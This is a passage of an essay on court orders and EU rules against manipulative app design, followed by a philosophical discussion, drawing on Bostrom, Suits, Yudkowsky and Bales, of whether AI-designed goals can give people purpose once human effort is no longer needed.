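| No push notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. or in school hours (New Mexico) | Messages from Meta | Nobody, though Meta may exempt messages from contacts and urgent alerts |
| Hidden "like" counts (New Mexico) | A score that Meta displays | A parent |
| No more than 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram together (New Mexico) | The teenager's own use | Nobody |
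| No feed based on past behaviour (California) | How the operator ranks posts | A parent |

The limit on notifications looks least paternalistic, because a teenager can still open Instagram at midnight if she wants to. The 90-hour monthly limit is the clearest case of paternalism, because it applies to a seventeen-year-old who runs her band's account as well as to one who can't put the phone down, and the order doesn't let parents lift it. The limit works out to about three hours a day, so it would mainly affect heavy users, who could still use TikTok after reaching it. The court cites data showing that the top 1% of New Mexico teenagers by time on Facebook spent at least 290 minutes a day there, or about 145 hours a month.

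The objection that these rules are paternalistic is weaker when they apply to children. Mill excluded children from his principle, and most parents steer their own children every day. The dispute is more about whether parents or the state should steer them, and California mostly leaves the decision to parents.

The orders do much less for adults. It could be a long time before a court quietens Ruth's streak. If she lived in New Mexico, Facebook and Instagram would show her a banner with links to safety information at least once a month. That respects her freedom, but it probably wouldn't persuade her to go to bed.

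### Europe's approach

The European Commission also challenged Meta, issuing a preliminary finding against the company in July 2026. Such a finding sets out the Commission's case and lets the company respond, so it doesn't establish a breach.

The European Union's AI Act covers adults as well as children. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies only when the techniques distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities linked to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

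These bans are hard to call paternalistic, because they forbid tricking people into bad decisions but still let people make bad decisions themselves. They also set a high bar for harm. If Ruth's app saved its race offers for Sunday nights, when she agrees to almost anything, it might well count as manipulative, but an unwanted £40 race entry is hardly significant harm. A coach that used the same trick to sell a crash diet to someone with an eating disorder would be much closer to being banned. An ordinary streak counter would probably be lawful, and so would a feed that wasted an hour of someone's time every evening for years.

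### Disputed science and protected speech

Critics of these cases argue that the harm is unproven. Three of Meta's expert witnesses in New Mexico testified that studies don't definitively show that social media damages mental health. The judge thought they had looked at the evidence too narrowly and preferred witnesses who had weighed surveys, experiments and clinical experience together.

One of those witnesses, Zachary Ward, estimated that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern they wouldn't have had without social media. Among children with any mental health concern, he estimated the share at 21%. These figures imply that nearly half of all children that age had at least one concern, so the category must be broad. Ward adjusted for other influences recorded in a state survey, but no survey records every influence. If children turn to Instagram because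 they are lonely, and the survey doesn't fully measure loneliness, this kind of analysis will count some of the effects of loneliness as effects of Instagram.

The judge could rule without certainty, however, because he had to decide only whether Meta was a substantial cause of the crisis. He accepted that poverty, abuse and other companies were causes too. He also avoided the argument over whether heavy use is an addiction, finding that for many teenagers it was "irresistibly compelling" to start scrolling and very hard to stop. A court can reasonably act on weaker evidence than a scientist would want, especially when the remedy is as mild as silencing phones at night. The 90-hour limit needs better evidence because it is more restrictive.

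Speech is the harder problem. The New Mexico judge allowed the case because it concerned Meta's design and not what users had posted. Although he had the power to silence notifications, he refused to order changes to autoplay, infinite scroll or the ranking algorithm that decides what teenagers see when they open the app. He thought such changes would alter how Meta presents other people's posts, and that the state's requests on ranking would probably violate both the First Amendment and Section 230. He also found those requests vague and worried about putting Meta at a disadvantage while its competitors kept the same features.

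Davila had taken nearly the opposite view of personalised feeds the day before. In his view, a platform that bans posts about self-harm is making a moral judgment, which the Constitution protects, but a platform makes no such judgment when it shows someone cat videos because software predicts she will watch them. The distinction is appealing, but a feed like Ruth's is not a mirror. The operator may have had nothing to say about running, but it chose to count a comment as worth ten times as much as a finished video, and that put the quarrel about the cheating runner first. With different weights, the same information about Ruth would have put the hill walk first.

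That choice may support Davila's conclusion better than his metaphor does, since a business can steer people without expressing an opinion, as it does with a slot machine. It is also awkward for lawmakers, because a company that ranked posts by kindness would be making the kind of value judgment Davila considers expressive, and so might have a stronger claim to constitutional protection than one that ranks them by clicks.

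## Goals from an AI when human effort is no longer needed

Ruth trains because she can't get fit any other way. Would she still have goals if she could? In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a "solved world", where people have developed superintelligent AI safely and used it well. They live in a "post-instrumental" condition, in which no practical purpose requires human effort.

Losing paid work is the easier part of the problem. Bostrom calls this shallow redundancy and thinks a good leisure culture could deal with it, according to Hammerton's (2024) review of *Deep Utopia*. Children and retired people already live without jobs. Under deep redundancy, people would also have no practical reason to do the things they now do for themselves. Tiny robots could condition Ruth's body while she slept, and an AI could edit Portuguese into the brain of the learner who wants to talk to her grandmother.

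If human effort were no longer needed, most instrumental goals would disappear. Ruth could still want to walk in the hills with her daughter for its own sake, but she would have no reason to train for the walks. Some final goals would be harder to achieve too. If she wants her daughter to need her, an AI that gives better advice and company could take that away. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom compares practical necessities to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together and gives them a shape.

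The case for accepting goals from an AI is strongest when human effort is no longer needed, because two common objections become much weaker. A designed goal can't distract Ruth from something more useful if nothing useful is left for her to do. And because her circumstances give her so few goals, people can't tell her to follow those instead. But as long as her daughter, her employer or a stranger needs her help, pursuing a goal that an app invents can take time away from goals that matter to somebody.

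### Artificial purpose

Bostrom thinks technology could give people in a solved world intense pleasure and a much deeper appreciation of art and science, but they might have nothing to do. His first remedy is artificial purpose, which people create by adopting a goal that nothing in their situation requires. A golfer, for example, wants to get the ball into the hole with a golf club, and would gain nothing by carrying it there. Ruth could similarly adopt the goal of climbing a hill on foot, without the robots' help. An AI could also design challenges to fit whatever abilities people have.

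Some people would find such goals fake, so Bostrom adds purposes that come from other people. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* gives an example in which person A pledges to be sad unless person B climbs Everest. If A can't keep the pledge unaided, she can have technology alter her brain so that she really will be sad. B cares about A, so he has a real reason to climb, and sending a robot instead wouldn't help. A also has a reason to make the pledge, because giving B a purpose makes a difference to his life.

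The reviewer calls this a little gimmicky. It also resembles emotional blackmail, because A's pledge pressures B through guilt, much as Janice's father pressured her. It is acceptable only if B wants such a purpose and can release A from the pledge when he has had enough. The reviewer suggests a more natural version, in which an athlete competes for a community that already cares about the result.

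Bostrom thinks less contrived examples are common. A couple who ask a friend to speak at their wedding may be disappointed if an AI writes the speech, however good it is. A grandmother may have wanted her descendants to remember her, and a machine can't do that for them. Many traditions also require people to take part themselves. According to Bayesian Investor's *Book review*, social ties like these are the main source of purpose in the book. Bayesian Investor complains that Bostrom says little about Eastern cultures that discourage attachment to purpose, an approach that might be a better answer to the whole problem.

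People could also agree to limit technology so that their efforts still count. A climber today could take a helicopter to the summit, but that wouldn't be climbing. For people who want real danger, Bostrom briefly suggests zones without machines that could rescue them. Astral Codex Ten asks what should happen if a climber falls into a crevasse there and begs for help. Her problem resembles Alice's with the junk food, except that waiting until noon the next day could kill her. She could agree on a safe word in advance, which would solve this but remove some of the danger she came for.

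Limits might also have to cover knowledge. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical computer that could read a weightlifter's genes and training plan and predict exactly how much he will lift in two years. A contest would then mostly test who had stuck to the plan. But such predictions wouldn't spoil every challenge, because a climber might enjoy a hard route even if a computer had told her she would reach the top.

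A more basic objection comes from the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, who holds that a meaningful life has to produce something of value. Bostrom accepts that people in a solved world would fail this test, but he asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate the good things around them. Hammerton replies that Bostrom shows only that one plausible theory of meaning allows meaningful lives in utopia, without defending that theory against its rivals or explaining how much pleasure would make up for a loss of meaning.

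### Suits's utopia of games

Bernard Suits, whose definition of a game Nguyen builds on, had already described a similar world in *The Grasshopper*. Machines there read people's minds and supply whatever they want. Suits argues that work is worth doing only for what it brings, so in this world people would do only what they value for its own sake. They would also get bored, and Vossen (2020) explains in *Envisioning Utopia* that boredom leaves them no choice but to turn to games. Suits concludes that playing games is the ideal of existence.

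Suits's utopia has room for much more than games like chess. If a machine can build a house in an instant, someone who builds one by hand has chosen an unnecessary obstacle, and so is playing a game by his definition. The same is true of growing food or doing research. Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), the blog of the legal scholar John Danaher, calls these activities games by default, as opposed to games that somebody designed.

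The obvious objection is that a goal invented to fill time isn't worth having. Suits himself took this objection seriously. In his book, the Grasshopper dreams that everyone is unknowingly playing a game, and that each person he convinces of this ceases to exist. *Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay* (Yorke, 2019) quotes a later article in which Suits wrote that people value their goals in life but exploit them in games. Yorke sets this remark aside because it conflicts with the rest of Suits's theory.

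The usual reply is that an activity can be worth more than its goal. Hurka (2019), in *From golf to Grand Theft Auto, why do we love playing games*, presents successful game players as Suits's purest example of the achievement people long for. Checkmate is useless, so whatever is good about reaching it must lie in the difficulty and skill of getting there. Hurka himself has defended only the weaker claim that game-playing is one good among several. That claim seems right, and it answers the objection for a person who also has friends and music, but it doesn't show that a life made up of games would be the best one.

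Nguyen's defence of games also applies less well to a life made up of games. It relies on players being able to stop and ask whether trying to win serves their wider purposes, but people whose purposes all come from games would have little else to judge by. This can lead to condemning people who refuse to play. According to Yorke, Suits's sequel, *Return of the Grasshopper*, treats them as the worst criminals in utopia because they "commit an offense against humanity itself".

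Yorke's main criticism is that nobody can say what the games would be. Suits's utopians never harm or wrong anyone, which seems to rule out boxing and games of deceit such as Diplomacy. With endless time, they would also tire of games of chance and might learn everything about chess. Danaher finds these standards too strict. Doctors in such a world could heal a boxer's injuries, and a bluff isn't a lie if everyone has agreed to a game of bluffing. People could also move on to a new game when an old one became dull. Chess might last longer than Yorke expects, because even if a machine solved it, people might not be able to follow the solution.

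In *Automation and Utopia*, Danaher (2019) supports a version of Suits's vision. He warns that automation can block human achievement, manipulate people and turn them into passive recipients of well-being. People could respond by merging with machines to stay useful, but he prefers that they withdraw into virtual worlds, where they can still act and achieve things. That would deal with passivity better than with manipulation, because whoever ran the virtual world would decide what was possible in it.

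### Fixed rules or a managed life

An AI could give people things to do without choosing anyone's goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues for this in *Free to Optimize*. He begins with the legal principle that courts should follow earlier decisions, even if later judges know better, because people can plan their lives only if they can predict the law. He thinks a powerful AI should similarly give people a world with better rules that are stable and simple enough for them to use. People know that gravity makes no exceptions, so instead of praying for it to spare their aeroplanes, they learn how it works and design around it.

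In his main example, an AI's goal is for Ruth to end up with at least $1,000,000. It predicts that she will earn $999,750, so it gives her $250. She earned 99.975% of the total herself, so the AI seems to have interfered very little, but it would have given her the whole million if it had predicted that she would earn nothing. Another AI gives her $1,000,000 regardless of what it predicts she will earn.

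| What the AI predicts Ruth will earn | Her total if it tops her up | Her total with a fixed gift |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

If the predictions are accurate, Ruth's effort makes no difference to her total in the middle column, while in the last column every dollar she earns raises her total by a dollar. The fixed gift helps her far more and controls her less. The same applies to goals. A coach that quietly made the hill easier whenever Ruth was about to give up would get her to the top every time, but her effort would no longer decide whether she got there, as it would on a hill that stayed the same.

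Yudkowsky points out that if the second AI had given Ruth the million because it wanted her total to be exactly $1,999,750, she would again have had no influence on the result, even though the AI did the same thing. Her freedom then seems, awkwardly, to depend on how the AI reasons. One commenter on the essay suggests a simpler test, asking what the AI would have done if she had worked more or less hard. That is easier to check, particularly if the AI has to publish its rule and keep to it.

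In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky applies the idea to the Culture, a society in Iain M. Banks's novels. Superintelligent machines called Minds run it, and its human citizens live in comfort for about four hundred years. To avoid feeling useless, they help less advanced civilisations. Yudkowsky objects that the Minds could do this faster and better, so the people have only "cute little roles". He thinks they need to make their own future, with the Minds kept out of the way. He also finds the Culture's games inadequate because they have no lasting consequences for the players' lives.

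His criticism is strongest against goals falsely presented as useful. If an AI tells Ruth that a rescue mission depends on her when it could do the job in a second, it deceives her about what makes the mission matter. A climb openly designed for her involves no such deception. It could also have lasting consequences, such as a friend she made on the way up or a bad knee that she chose not to have repaired.

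Another commenter points out that the improvements people want may be too complicated for fixed rules that work automatically, as gravity does. A rule against harming people against their will requires constant judgment about what counts as harm, so something intelligent would have to apply it. Fixed rules also aren't neutral, since whoever decides that there will be no rescues on Everest is also deciding that some climbers will die there. And they don't help a person who can't think of anything she wants to do. She may need someone to suggest a goal, as a friend would. An AI could keep most of Yudkowsky's protection by following fixed rules in general and making suggestions to people who ask for them.

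### When one party designs another's desires

Bostrom also expects human nature to become fully malleable in a solved world. An AI could then make Ruth love climbing, instead of offering her a mountain and waiting to see if she liked it. In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) examines people's similar power over AI systems. He asks whether it would be wrong to create AIs that matter morally and want only to serve us. He makes the case as favourable as he can by supposing that the servants are happy, never have to do anything immoral and could leave whenever they liked. They have also wanted to serve since they came into existence, so nobody has overwritten any earlier wishes.

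Bales argues that creating AI servants that want to serve would still impair their autonomy, for two reasons. First, such a servant cleans a room only because a human wants it clean, so all its aims derive from someone else's. Bales compares it to the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife who chooses her clothes, her guests and everything else to please her husband. She seems to lack self-respect, and the servant has even fewer wishes of its own than she does. Second, the servant's makers chose its desires to suit themselves, which shows a lack of respect for it as an agent.

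The argument assumes that autonomy depends on a person's history and relationships, and that there are some things she cannot autonomously want. On Frankfurt's account, a servant that wholeheartedly wanted to serve would probably count as autonomous. Bales supports the assumption about history with Mele's version of the hypnotist case, in which a dean hypnotises Beth, a student who is thriving in her own way, to make her as industrious as her fellow student Ann. Beth then works as hard as Ann, but only Ann's industriousness seems to be her own.

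Most of this doesn't carry over to people who get goals from an AI today. Ruth existed before the app, has many desires it didn't shape, and can give up the marathon. Bales makes a similar point about labradors, which people bred to enjoy fetching, partly to make hunting easier. A labrador also wants many other things, and it often wants to fetch when nobody wants it to. He also suspects that a being can remain autonomous even if its maker chose its goals, provided the maker aimed at its flourishing and left it substantial freedom to reflect on how to flourish. So Bales gives no reason to reject designed goals in general.

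Two of his questions do apply to people. The first is whose interests the desire serves, which counts against an app that made Ruth want races because racers renew their subscriptions. The second, which he takes from Mele, is whether she can shed the desire. An AI that rewired her to love climbing and removed every doubt she might have would do to her what the dean did to Beth, even if it was trying to help her. It would be different if she had asked for the change and could reverse it, as someone might ask for help learning to love Bach.

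Bales's argument also suggests a limit on purposes that come from other people. If B only fulfilled his friends' pledges, his aims would be as derivative as the servant's. Friends avoid this when each gives to the other and has other things to care about.

### A friend, a faith or an AI

A purpose from an AI may differ in kind from one that comes from a friend, a faith or a tradition. One way to test this is to ask what would happen to the purpose if the person learned exactly where it came from.

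A game passes this test easily. If Ruth discovered that an AI had invented her favourite card game last week, she could enjoy it just as much. *Grasshopper Theology*, a Christian response to Suits, argues that games matter "only because game players say they do". Such a goal doesn't need a special origin, so an AI can supply it as well as anyone.

Faith is different, because a believer fasts on the assumption that God wants her to. If she found out that an AI had made up her religion to give her something to do, she would probably stop, and would be right to feel cheated. Astral Codex Ten raises the possibility that a superintelligence might work out which religion is true. Religious practice would lose its purpose if none were, whereas proof of a particular religion might make going to church as routine as paying taxes, though many believers would surely prefer certainty.

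Traditions fall somewhere in between. Everyone knows people invented them, and they matter partly because earlier generations cared about keeping them. An AI could design a midwinter festival, but at first it would be only entertainment. If Ruth's grandchildren still held it because she had loved it, they would have a reason to hold it that the AI couldn't have given her at the start.

A friend's request can give someone a purpose only if the friend really wants something. If Ruth turns down a walk with her daughter, her daughter will be disappointed, but an AI without feelings wouldn't be, however warmly it had asked. Developers could perhaps build an AI that really minded if Ruth said no, but they would have designed its desires to give Ruth a purpose, and Bales's objection would apply to their treatment of the AI.

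So an AI can openly give people good games, but it can't make people needed by telling them they are. It could still help them find others who do want them. It might tell Ruth that the choir is short of an alto and would rather have a neighbour than a perfect recording, or that an old friend has been hoping for a handwritten letter from her. The purpose would then come from the choir or the friend, and she could check with them that it was real.
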